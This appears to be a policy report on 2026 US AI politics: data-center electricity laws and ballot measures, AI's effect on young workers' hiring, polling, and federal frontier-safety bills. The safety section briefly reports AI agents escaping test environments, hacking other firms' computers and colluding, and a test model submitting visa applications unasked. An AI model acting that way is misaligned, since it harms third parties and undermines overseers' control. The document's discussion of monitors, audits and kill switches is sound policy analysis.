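| Ratepayer Protection Act | 100 megawatts, new contracts | States consider making data centers pay | Passed House, blocked in Senate |
| GRID Savings Act | 150 megawatts | Pay for grid upgrades under FERC rules | Introduced |
| GRID Act | 20 megawatts | Use only off-grid power | Introduced |
| Affordability and Jobs Act | Large computing sites | Pay assigned transmission costs | Law |

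### What voters did in November

Gioino reports 41 local ballot measures in ten states, with voters siding against the industry in 40. Edwards (2026), in *How Democrats could unleash sweeping data center crackdown*, gives the same total and the same single exception. Edwards describes the 40 as votes for some form of restriction or ban, so they include restrictions as well as bans.

The near-sweep is weaker evidence than it looks. In a Gallup poll in March 2026, 71 percent of Americans opposed a data center in their area. If 71 percent of voters in every town felt that way, the industry would lose all 41 measures. The measures also appeared in places where somebody had organised to put them on the ballot. The results confirm that the majority in the polls turns out and votes the same way, but they don't show how strongly those voters feel. Polls on AI in general have not shown that the majorities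 they find vote accordingly.

Edwards also reports Newsweek's finding that the lawmakers who most strongly supported faster data center building were the most likely to lose their seats. Party could explain this pattern, because 2026 was a very bad year for Republicans and the Republican president was the leading advocate of building. In an invented example, 100 incumbents support data centers, 80 of them Republicans, and 100 do not, 40 of them Republicans. If Republicans lose 20 percent of their races and Democrats lose 5 percent, whatever their views on data centers, then 17 supporters and 11 of the others lose, although the issue changed no votes.

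Newsweek's finding, as Edwards reports it, does not compare Republicans with other Republicans in equally competitive seats, as a fair test would. The best-known case, Husted's loss to Brown, does not settle the matter either. The Senate Republicans' campaign committee had warned that data centers made Husted vulnerable, and he lost even though he had sponsored the ratepayer bill. But Brown had lost Ohio's other Senate seat by less than four points in 2024, when the state voted heavily for Trump, so an ordinary midterm swing could have been enough to defeat Husted.

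In November 2025, Democrats won two seats on Georgia's utility commission, which sets electricity rates, by more than 20 points. The campaign was largely about power bills, and Georgia had not elected a Democrat to a state-level office since 2006. Turnout was low, and city elections helped bring out Democrats, but a margin that large is hard to explain unless power bills also mattered.

### Whether this is AI regulation

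The legal texts hardly mention what the computers are used for. The Ratepayer Protection Act defines the customers it covers by their data storage and computing equipment, so a site that holds bank records or streams films would qualify if it were large enough. The GRID Act covers any private data center above its threshold. These are utility laws, and the local moratoria are land-use laws. A company that trains a frontier model on rented machines owes nothing directly under them, though the company it rents from may charge more.

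They would also change AI development very little unless they stopped construction. A 100-megawatt AI data center costs around \$5 billion including its chips, so the \$200 million of grid equipment in the earlier example would add about 4 percent. This small increase helps explain why so many companies signed a pledge to pay. A moratorium or the GRID Act's off-grid rule could delay a project by years, which would cost a company far more than the grid equipment.

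Under the definition at the start, either GRID bill would be a major AI law if enacted. The permitting law is not one, because most of it is about other things. But if a binding clause in a broader statute counts, it is reasonable to say that the first federal rule on AI's costs became law on December 3, 2026, and that electricity bills were the reason.

The opposition to data centers is harder to classify than the laws, but the dispute looks like one about local development. Residents complain mostly about bills, water and noise, as they might about a large warehouse or a power plant. Building-trades unions have no particular reason to like AI, but they support data centers because their members build them.

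Some evidence suggests that opposition to data centers also reflects dislike of AI. In the same Gallup poll, only 53 percent opposed a nuclear plant nearby, 18 points fewer than opposed a data center, although most people would think a reactor more dangerous. The gap may be partly because a nuclear plant supplies power and employs hundreds of people, while a data center uses power and employs few. But dislike of AI may also contribute, and a town meeting is one of the few places where people who dislike AI can block a project. Some politicians have linked data centers to broader objections to AI. After the election, Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona called for Democrats to begin the new Congress with a pause on advanced AI development, and Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had already proposed a national halt to AI data center construction. A poll that asked the same residents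 about an AI data center and an equally large one for ordinary computing would help separate dislike of AI from economic concerns.

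## Jobs, wealth and public opinion on AI, 2023–2026

Rising electricity prices show up on a household's monthly bill. The effect of AI on jobs is harder to see, because the clearest sign so far is that companies have hired fewer young people, and people don't find out about jobs that companies decided not to advertise.

### Fewer young people hired

The best-known evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, a Stanford study by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026). They used records from the payroll company ADP for 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month at a fixed set of firms. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could do, and compared workers of the same age across the groups.

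Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups. In the other three it grew by about 10 percent. Had the exposed groups kept pace, they would have reached 1.10 times their old size instead of 0.89, a shortfall of

$$1 - \frac{0.89}{1.10} \approx 0.19,$$

or 19 percent. The same measure gave 15 percent in July 2025. Older workers in the same occupations showed no comparable gap, and total employment at these firms rose by about 6 percent.

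The gap came mainly from reduced hiring rather than dismissals, and base pay hardly changed. Using Anthropic's data on what people ask its Claude models to do, the Stanford team found that the declines were concentrated in occupations where AI mostly does tasks in place of people. Employment was flat or rising in occupations where AI mostly helps people do their tasks.

In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) say that they cannot tell how much of the gap AI caused. Fortune (2026) reports that economists at Google attributed the earlier version of the finding to interest rates. That explanation has weakened, because the gap kept widening long after rates peaked. Education is a stronger alternative explanation. The gap shrinks when the researchers adjust for how much schooling each occupation requires, and Andy Hall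 points out in an essay for Free Systems that recent graduates' unemployment rate rose above the rate for all workers in late 2018, four years before ChatGPT. But if AI replaces the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, adjusting for education also removes part of AI's effect.

Government records show a similar pattern. Tucker (2026), in *You're (not) Hired*, compared combinations of industry and state and found that employment of workers aged 22 to 24 fell by 12 percent in the most exposed fifth over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, again mostly because of reduced hiring. Hiring began to fall immediately, which raises a little doubt that AI was the cause, since few companies could have reorganised their work around a chatbot within months.

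In France, companies hired fewer young workers in occupations exposed to AI, but young workers also left their jobs less often. *Generative AI*, a study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues for the French central bank, examined permanent contracts from 2019 to March 2026. According to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*, hires of people aged 21 to 29 fell by 28 percent in the most exposed occupations and 7.5 percent in the least exposed. The drop in the most exposed occupations amounts to about 75,000 fewer hires a year. The number of contracts that ended also fell, by 23 percent in the most exposed occupations and 6 percent in the least exposed. Companies that used AI intensively employed about as many people as other companies.

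The Canadian evidence is weaker still. Statistics Canada found in November 2026 that young people had more trouble getting hired but that AI was not necessarily to blame, according to CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026). Signal49's *AI on the Horizon*, summarising an earlier study by the same agency, notes that businesses had cut hiring regardless of an occupation's exposure to AI, and that almost 90 percent of firms that adopted AI reported no change in employment. But the Bank of Canada, which looked at unemployment, found that since 2019 unemployed people in highly exposed occupations have had more trouble finding work than others, though workers in those occupations were no more likely to lose or leave their jobs.

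American companies attributed 208,000 layoffs to AI from May 2023 to October 2026, according to a Goldman Sachs count that Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. That is about 5,000 a month, compared with the roughly 1.7 million people US employers lay off or discharge in an ordinary month. The count depends on what companies say publicly. A company may blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway because investors like the explanation, or avoid mentioning AI to escape criticism.

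The hiring gap looks small compared with the unemployment thresholds that Hall and Anton Leicht proposed. About 12.5 million Americans aged 22 to 25 have jobs. If two-fifths of them, or 5 million, work in the two most exposed groups, a 19 percent shortfall means about 1.2 million missing jobs. That would be 0.7 percent of the labor force even if AI caused the whole gap and nobody found other work, but many did. A graduate who becomes an electrician instead of a programmer adds nothing to unemployment but widens the measured gap, because the exposed group loses a worker and the comparison group gains one.

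### The two-point threshold

Hall's forecast that a real backlash needs a two-point rise in unemployment, with AI blamed for it, rests on a figure that the Free Systems essay calls "obviously arbitrary". The rule behind it, a point of the vote lost for each point of unemployment, would support a lower one. In 2024 Trump won Wisconsin by 0.9 points, Michigan by 1.4 and Pennsylvania by 1.7, and would have lost the presidency without those three states. A voter who switches sides takes one vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, so the share $s$ that must switch to erase a margin $m$ is only

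$$s = \frac{m}{2} = \frac{1.7}{2} \approx 0.9$$

points in Pennsylvania, and less in the other two. By Hall's own rule, a one-point rise in unemployment would have been enough in an election that close. Leicht's one-point threshold is therefore about as well supported as Hall's.

The rule also predicts only that a party will lose votes, not what voters will ask for. Robert Durr found that policy mood moves to the right when Americans expect a worse economy, which suggests that some would want less government. Hall's second condition, a clear public story that AI is to blame, fills this gap, but Hall offers no way to measure it. The vote estimates come from ordinary recessions, in which output and employment fall together. Hall expects an AI shock to bring rapid growth, a small group of very rich winners and millions out of work, and admits that the estimates may not hold.

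A smaller shock could do more damage. Hall cites a 1973 paper by George Stigler, who observed that economic downturns change the votes of far more people than they directly hurt. Stephen Ansolabehere, Marc Meredith and Erik Snowberg later attributed this to voters judging the national economy partly by how people like themselves are doing. A lawyer with a secure job may therefore change sides because friends' children cannot find work. The young workers missing from the payroll data could matter politically in this way, although they barely affect the unemployment rate.

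Economists do not expect a shock on Hall's scale. In a Forecasting Research Institute survey that Hall cites, they predicted unemployment of about 5 percent, and 6 percent in 2030 even if AI advanced rapidly. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has warned of 10 to 20 percent unemployment within five years.

The November 2026 midterms came before any such shock, so they can't show what happens after one, but they do test Hall's view in May that there was no backlash yet. A backlash in Hall's sense involves concrete demands for punitive policies, and the local votes to restrict or ban data centers fit that description well. Hall had partly answered this point in the May essay by endorsing the journalist Matthew Yglesias's argument that opposition to data centers has more to do with local building than with AI.

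That answer does not cover the calls to slow AI itself. In September 2026 Mike Rogers, a Republican candidate for the Senate, said "we must slow down development of AI" (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic*). Rogers was responding to safety warnings from the heads of the AI companies, and unemployment had not risen by anything close to two points. Hall may still be right about what job losses would do, but a demand to restrict AI reached both parties' campaigns without them.

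### Bills about work

Lawmakers have written many bills about AI at work, but few concern the number of jobs. Hall used AI coding agents to collect the AI bills that state legislatures had considered over three years. Most dealt with immediate problems, especially children's safety and schools. The labor bills mainly sought to limit how employers could monitor workers or use software to hire and fire them. Democrats wrote most of the bills on surveillance and automated decisions, while Republicans preferred bills to collect data, encourage reporting on job losses and plan for training. As of May 2026, Hall had found no state or federal bill that responded to mass displacement of workers with populist measures.

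In 2025 California's legislature passed SB 7, which supporters called the No Robo Bosses Act. It would have required employers to warn workers before using software to make decisions about them, and barred employers from relying on software alone to discipline or dismiss anyone. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that October, two weeks after signing SB 53, the safety law for frontier developers. He objected that SB 7's notice requirements would burden any business that used even harmless tools.

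Stigler's theory of regulation helps explain why California's safety bill became law and its labor bill did not. SB 53 binds a few developers, some of which did not oppose it. SB 7 would have bound nearly every large employer in the state, and business associations already represented those employers. The bill would have protected many workers, but most of them did not know whether an employer had ever used software to evaluate them.

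Enforcement can be weak where such laws exist. Since 2023 New York City has required employers to publish a yearly bias audit of software that screens job applicants. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers for their 2024 study *Null Compliance* and found audits from only 18. The law applies only when software substantially replaces human judgment, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does.

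Counting the jobs that AI eliminates has also proved difficult. In 2025 New York State added a box to the form that companies file before mass layoffs, to be ticked if automation was a cause, and for months no company ticked it. The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, a federal bill that Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Mark Warner introduced in November 2025, would make large companies report both layoffs due to AI and positions they decided not to fill because of it. The number of positions left unfilled because of AI matters more, given what the payroll studies show, but companies can dispute it more easily. Congress has not passed the bill, though the draft Great American AI Act contains a similar requirement to disclose layoffs.

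The AI companies have proposed the most ambitious economic measures. According to Hall, OpenAI suggested a 32-hour working week at full pay, a tax on robots and a national wealth fund that AI companies would help to finance. Anthropic floated wealth funds, taxes on computing power and aid for displaced workers, modelled on the aid Congress gives people who lose their jobs to trade. Hall doubts any of this will become law in its present form, because the people who would benefit have not yet organised to bargain for it. When they do, Hall expects them to ask for much more, including bans on AI in some industries and far heavier taxes.

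Hall's own suggestion is a law that would commit the companies to share profits or compensate workers only if measured unemployment passed a set level. Legislators who disagree about whether the losses will come could still agree on such a bill, and companies that believe their own reassurances about jobs should have little reason to object. But the law would need an official measure of job losses due to AI, and judging by the blank boxes on New York's form, that is a long way off.

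Wealth has entered the argument mostly through the stock market. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filing to sell shares to the public in October 2026 showed revenue of \$16.3 billion and a net loss of \$80.7 billion for half a year. Senator Elizabeth Warren objected that the sale would speed up a technology that Anthropic itself calls potentially catastrophic, while ordinary Americans would bear the losses if the AI boom collapsed. She combined the safety and economic arguments, and asked the company for answers rather than calling for a particular law. Representative Greg Casar also promised that a Democratic House would summon AI chief executives to testify. The House can hold hearings without Senate votes or a presidential signature, and Kefauver's hearings on drug prices show how much material hearings can produce for a later bill.

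### What people believe and what decides their votes

Polls taken within weeks of each other in the autumn of 2026 seem to describe different countries.

| Poll | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York Times/Siena, October | Most important issue for your vote | Under 0.5% named AI or data centers |
| Reuters/Ipsos, October | Most important problem facing the country | 3% chose AI |
| Politico, September | Risk that AI will destroy humanity | 63% said at least moderate |
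| David Shor, September | Will AI cause mass unemployment? | 80% said somewhat or very likely |

The first two questions measure salience and allow each respondent only one answer, so if every voter ranked AI fifth, it would get zero percent in both polls. In the Times/Siena poll, the economy came first with 22 percent and AI tied for nineteenth.

Even a voter who ranks AI highly may have no reason to vote on it. A common way to describe the choice between two candidates is

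$$V = \sum_i w_i d_i,$$

where $w_i$ is how much issue $i$ matters to the voter and $d_i$ is how much better the voter thinks the first candidate would handle it. The voter picks the first candidate if $V$ is positive. Suppose a voter fears that AI will destroy humanity but expects both candidates to do nothing about it. Then $d_i$ is zero for AI, and the fear drops out of the sum however large $w_i$ is.

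The poll on extinction also shows less than it seems to. "At least a moderate risk" covers a wide range of beliefs, and some respondents may have chosen it to express a general dislike of AI. Yet 17 percent of both Trump and Harris voters called the destruction of humanity "almost certain", and they evidently still planned to vote based on the cost of living. People can hold alarming opinions about distant dangers for years without acting on them, as they do about nuclear war.

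Campaign advertising can make voters think about AI more often or show them that the candidates differ on it. Just before the election, Hashim and colleagues reported that messages the Democratic House campaign committee posted for allied groups mentioned AI or data centers in almost half of the key battleground races. Many attacked Republicans for backing \$80 billion in tax breaks for data center developers. Technology and AI ranked sixth among topics by Democratic advertising spending, ahead of crime. One Montana advertisement featured the safety researcher Paul Christiano warning of human extinction.

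Campaigns have good reason to learn what moves voters, so their spending is better evidence of an issue's salience than a single survey question. It is still imperfect evidence, because groups with a cause buy advertisements to raise their issue whether or not it wins seats, and the tax-break message would work nearly as well against any unpopular industry. Hashim thinks AI mattered mainly by adding to worries about corruption, jobs and electricity bills.

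Brad Carson, who leads a network of campaign groups that favor AI safety rules, argues that a small number of intense voters can be enough. Suppose 3 percent of voters decide on AI alone and split 80 to 20 for one candidate, when they would otherwise have split evenly. That candidate's margin grows by

$$3 \times (0.80 - 0.20) = 1.8$$

points, which would decide a close race. With 0.5 percent of voters the gain is 0.3 points, which rarely would. The choice between the two polls therefore matters a great deal to Carson's argument. The Reuters/Ipsos figure is the less suitable of the two, because it measures what people think is wrong with the country, and not what decides their vote.

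### What survey experiments add

AI rules aimed at safety do well when researchers ask people to choose between proposals. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. Each respondent saw nine pairs of invented proposals, with three pairs each on AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. The proposals varied at random in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms wrote the rules, and whether the rules were national or international. This conjoint design shows how much each feature affects a proposal's chance of being chosen.

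Respondents chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation, or about 56 percent of the time against 44. The other two features had roughly a quarter of that effect. The figure understates the preference, because in about 43 percent of pairs both proposals had the same aim, and safety then had no effect on the choice. If $p$ is the chance that the safety proposal wins when the two aims differ,

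$$0.43 \times 0.50 + 0.57\,p = 0.56,$$

so $p$ is about 0.61. That is a solid majority but not an overwhelming one. It was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States, and in China it was too small to rule out chance. Political ideology made no difference to it, while people who saw AI as risky or expected it to affect them personally favored safety more.

These results do not show that the public prefers safety rules to economic ones. Respondents weighed safety against innovation, not against jobs or lower bills, and the safety option promised to protect people "against AI harms". Each set of questions began with a short list of benefits and risks, and job loss is one of the main risks that Lundgren and Tallberg associate with AI at work. A respondent afraid of losing a job could reasonably have chosen safety for that reason. The experiment also asks people about a subject that most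 of them would never have raised, so it measures opinion but not salience.

In three experiments reported in *No Rage Against the Machines* (2019), the political scientist Baobao Zhang told American workers about the effects of automation on jobs. The workers became more convinced that automation threatened American jobs, but their views on welfare, immigration and trade did not change. If the same holds for AI, alarming news about employment would make people more anxious without creating demand for any particular law.

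Marta Golin and Christopher Rauh reached a different result in a later study, *The Impact of Fear of Automation* (2022). They gave American workers an estimate of the chance that machines would take over their own occupation, and this changed the workers' support for redistribution and their willingness to join a union. The two findings could both hold if people respond politically to a threat to themselves but not to a threat to workers in general. Both studies predate ChatGPT, and neither asked about rules on AI developers.

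Polls that cover both jobs and safety tend to find high concern about both. In August 2025 a Reuters/Ipsos poll found 71 percent of Americans worried that AI would put too many people out of work permanently, and 77 percent worried that rival countries would use it to cause political chaos. Shor's 80 percent for mass unemployment is higher than Politico's 63 percent for extinction, but the questions use different scales, and one is about likelihood and the other about risk. Hashim and colleagues also cite a poll in which 60 percent wanted to slow AI down to make it safe even if China got ahead. That question poses a trade-off, but between safety and competition with China, not between safety and jobs.

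*Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025), by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, reports three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Respondents worried more about present harms, such as biased decisions, misinformation and lost jobs, than about catastrophe. Reading about catastrophe made people more worried about it but no less worried about present harms. Voters' concern about one does not seem to reduce their concern about the other, although the two may still compete for Congress's limited voting time.

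## Safety incidents and federal frontier bills, 2026

In polls in the autumn of 2026, almost no Americans named AI as the issue that would decide their vote. But by early December, Congress had two bills and a detailed draft on frontier model safety. Their sponsors mostly cited that summer's incidents with AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own. Agents had escaped from test environments and broken into other companies' computers, and some had colluded with one another.

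### The case lawmakers made

Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator from California, had been hearing for years that AI might threaten humanity. On September 13, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) described developers losing control of "rogue collusive AI agents" as an early sign of that threat. He wanted a law that would put independent monitors inside every AI company.

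Three days later, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organizations wrote to the Senate's leaders. They argued that the summer's incidents and several whistleblowers' accounts called for binding safety standards set by the government rather than the companies. They also wanted mandatory independent audits and freedom for states to go further. Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the conservative Institute for Family Studies signed alongside the AI safety groups, but the letter included no requests on jobs, prices or taxes.

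In November Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, outlined their own bill. Jacobs complained that companies wrote their own rules while their models hacked other firms (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

Politicians write such statements to persuade, so the statements are better evidence of which argument works in Congress than of each sponsor's motives. The sponsors cite break-ins and escapes, not deaths. The closest historical parallel is thalidomide, which frightened Americans even though it had done most of its harm abroad.

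### Clearance before release

The executive branch acted before Congress did. In June the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's newest models. Lawrence (2026) reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior official said the company's "recklessness" over vulnerabilities in one of them, Fable 5, had damaged the government's trust. President Trump also issued Executive Order 14409 that month. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) starts with that order in describing what has become a de facto licensing system.

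Until July, Anthropic and OpenAI chose which companies could use their most powerful models first. The White House then took over that choice, according to CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), although an official denied that the government approves releases. In August the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing new models and planned to exempt lower-cost open models, which anyone can download, Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*. It had not published the framework by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In mid-October Conner was still asking which models the framework covered and who had access to it.

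The review has a thin legal basis because an executive order can direct federal agencies but cannot by itself make a private company ask permission to sell a product. On paper, companies submit their models by choice. Hess (2026), in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, listed whether the review was really voluntary among the questions still open in July. The June export controls are a reason to doubt that it is. A 2018 statute lets Commerce restrict exports on national-security grounds, and a company that could lose its foreign customers overnight will hesitate to refuse a test.

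The stated motive for the clearance system was security, and in July the White House also set up a clearinghouse with private companies to deal with software vulnerabilities. But security does not fully explain the system. Nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it, so exempting cheaper ones makes sense only if they are also less dangerous. The official also complained as much about Anthropic's attitude as about its model. None of these accounts connects the clearance system to jobs or electricity bills.

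In late September, six companies signed an accord with Trump, promising internal controls, audits and board oversight. Mascellino (2026) describes the accord as voluntary in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Trump called it "morally binding", and the White House was considering whether to give it legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026). The administration then created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence.

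On October 15, the task force adopted a charter that gave it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to decide how the government should handle AI. Its leaders warned companies not to delay reporting incidents, and its first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. But the task force discussed no new laws or rules at the meeting, as Stan (2026) noted in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

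On December 3 the White House published deadlines for the accord's promises (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By December 31 SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic are each to form a team that monitors model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31 they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they will "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The White House set no deadline for finishing the audits, so a company that hires an auditor by December 31 will have kept that promise even if the audit takes years.

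Electricity policy also began with a voluntary White House pledge, and a binding rule on transmission costs followed. The AI accord might lead to a statute too, though nothing requires it to.

### How the bills differ

| Text | Who examines the models | How the government stops one | Effect on stronger state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July | Private organizations with a federal license | Commerce Secretary's emergency order | Overrides them |
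| FRONTIER Act, November | Independent organizations | Power to block dangerous models | Leaves them |
| MONITOR Act, December | Independent organizations | No release without approval | Leaves them |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | Commerce Secretary's order | Leaves them |
| Anthropic's draft, October | Private evaluators who certify themselves | Court order that Commerce must request | Overrides them |

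Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the first FRONTIER Act in July with two more members from each party. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office describes three levels of requirements. Any company that has trained a model with more than $10^{26}$ operations would have to publish a report on each new frontier model and tell a new under secretary of commerce about critical safety incidents. A company that had also taken in more than \$50 million and spent at least \$1 billion on AI development over three years would need a published safety plan and a yearly audit. A company with more than \$5 billion in revenue and \$10 billion in spending would have to retain a federally licensed evaluator with access to its records at any time. Roughly five companies are that large, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong post.

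The evaluator would judge whether a company had reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it. This test is loose because a developer could pass it without taking worthwhile precautions. Suppose a model promises \$200 billion in benefits and carries a 1 percent chance of a \$1 trillion disaster. The expected harm is \$10 billion, so the model would pass easily, even if the developer had skipped a \$1 billion precaution that would have reduced the expected harm by \$5 billion.

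An evaluator who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final order 90, and the company could demand a hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. Disobeying an order would carry a fine of up to \$10 million a day. According to its October filing, Anthropic takes in about \$90 million a day, so the maximum fine would be about 11 percent of its daily revenue. Willful disobedience would also be a crime, which would probably worry executives more than the fine.

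The emergency power covers only models above the $10^{26}$ threshold, a gap that became obvious only in December. Most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models did not reach the threshold, so the Secretary could not have suspended them under the bill, however dangerous they proved. The under secretary could raise the threshold by rule but not lower it.

In November Trahan released a new version that leaves stronger state laws in force and sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte has not formally joined it, though Hashim and colleagues report that the two are still talking.

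Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to a release that Targeted News Service carried. It would require government approval before a company released an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect write the administration's current practice into law. Licensing changes what happens when officials do nothing. An unexamined model would stay off the market under MONITOR, whereas under FRONTIER it stays on the market until officials order its removal. Drug law made a similar change in 1938.

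The SAFE AI Act, the draft by Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy, is the strictest. Government staff would test models inside the companies, including before any internal use. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and developers would be liable when their models took unintended actions against third parties. The draft would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office in the Commerce Department, make companies set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the resources they use to develop models. The center could require a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that it could effectively ban fully automated AI research.

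Growth limits respond to a recent finding. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, estimated in early November that capabilities at Anthropic were improving about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI's own part in the research, according to Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*

A limit on computing power alone would not hold capabilities still. Suppose the center let a company double its training compute each year, while better methods cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of three, as Epoch AI estimated in 2024. The company's effective compute would grow by

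$$2 \times 3 = 6$$

times a year. To slow it further, the center would have to limit the research that produces better methods, and AI now does much of that research. A direct limit on capabilities would avoid this problem, but the center would need a measure of capability that companies could not game.

Hashim and colleagues consider timing the draft's biggest problem. The Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most other measures would start 18 months after enactment. If Congress passed the bill in March 2027, they would take effect in September 2028. By then, at Epoch's rate, the compute needed for a given capability would have fallen to about a fifth of its level at enactment. The government needs some time to write standards and hire people who can test frontier models. But the July FRONTIER Act allowed only 180 days for its main rules, which suggests that 18 months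 is generous.

### Anthropic's draft

In October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. A spokesperson confirmed the draft and said it reflected proposals the company had promoted since June, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

The draft broadly resembles the July FRONTIER Act. Outside evaluators would examine the companies and report an imminent danger within 72 hours. The government could block a model that risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than \$1 billion in damage. But the evaluators would need no license, and the companies could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who expects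 auditors to compete by offering the least bothersome audit at the lowest price.

To stop a model, Commerce would have to persuade a federal court, which would owe no deference to the department or the evaluators. The court would have to weigh the harm an order might do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety group, points out that the draft does not require the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model in use. The draft would also bar state courts and legislatures from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Hashim concludes that the draft might make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is under existing law.

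Anthropic had reasons to want a judge involved. The administration that imposed the June export controls openly distrusted the company, and an official who can stop a dangerous model can also punish a company for its politics. Courts are the usual protection against that. But the draft's court requirement would delay action when the danger is by definition imminent. The July FRONTIER Act handles this problem better because it lets the Secretary act first, then requires the Secretary to defend an order that soon expires.

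Hashim says the draft has good rules on company security and on models that escape containment. Its main defect is that it is too rigid, since it would override state frontier laws and never let Commerce set standards for evaluators or for a safe model. Safety advocates attacked the leaked text within days, and Anthropic said it would revise the bill (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*), although Stigler would have expected an industry to win rules like these.

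### What opened the issue

Safety concerns first prompted all these texts, but the summer's incidents came too late to have done so. Obernolte and Trahan published the draft behind the FRONTIER Act on June 4. By then California and New York had passed their frontier laws, and Anthropic's hacking model Mythos had alarmed officials in April. Hashim writes that safety mattered much less politically in early summer than it did by October.

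The incidents seem to have changed what lawmakers would accept. In July the leading bipartisan bill would have set federal rules in exchange for ending state ones, but by December all three main proposals left stronger state laws in place. Party politics also contributed. Many Democrats had already rejected the July bill because it overrode state laws, and the party's leaders resented Trahan for negotiating without them, according to *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026).

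The sponsors of the Great American AI Act dropped its economic provisions early. The June draft also covered AI's effects on the workforce, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026), and DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) lists sections on AI education and data centers' energy efficiency. Seven weeks later, the sponsors introduced only the frontier rules, in a July bill whose nine sections don't cover jobs, wages, taxes or electricity. The SAFE draft's liability rule decides who pays for harm, but its purpose is to make developers careful.

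Democrats with economic demands wrote separate bills. Jacobs, a sponsor of the SAFE draft, had joined Representative Greg Casar in August to propose a tax program for workers threatened by AI. Senator Ruben Gallego published a plan for a public jobs program modeled on the New Deal. The separation looks deliberate in Jacobs's case, since the same legislator worked on both subjects within months.

Economic anger may still help pass a safety law, because a Democratic Congress that passed one in 2027 would owe its majority largely to voters concerned about the cost of living.

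### Counting the votes

Unpassed bills lapse when the new Congress meets in January, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Hashim still expects a bill stronger than the July FRONTIER Act to become law within months. Hashim argues, in part, that Republicans who have just lost badly will feel freer to vote against Trump, and that AI companies preparing for a Democratic president will soften their opposition. Hashim also thinks Trump may blame the advisers who led the party to defeat.

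The Senate is the first obstacle. With 56 seats, Democrats would need four Republicans to reach 60 votes, and one more for every Democrat who votes no. In October Hashim and Irwin called winning over Republicans "much easier said than done". Some Republicans could in principle be won over. Maloy is a sponsor of the SAFE draft, and Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, has endorsed a kill switch for models that "go rogue".

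State laws will be the hardest subject to settle. Adam Thierer, an analyst who favors light regulation, says there will be no compromise unless Democrats get serious about overriding them. But Republicans disagree among themselves. Chip Roy, a conservative from Texas, called a federal override a "non-starter" in June, the Washington Examiner reported, and Maloy wants room for Utah to write its own rules. Four Republican senators who share Maloy's view would be enough, but four from the party's pro-industry wing might demand an override in exchange.

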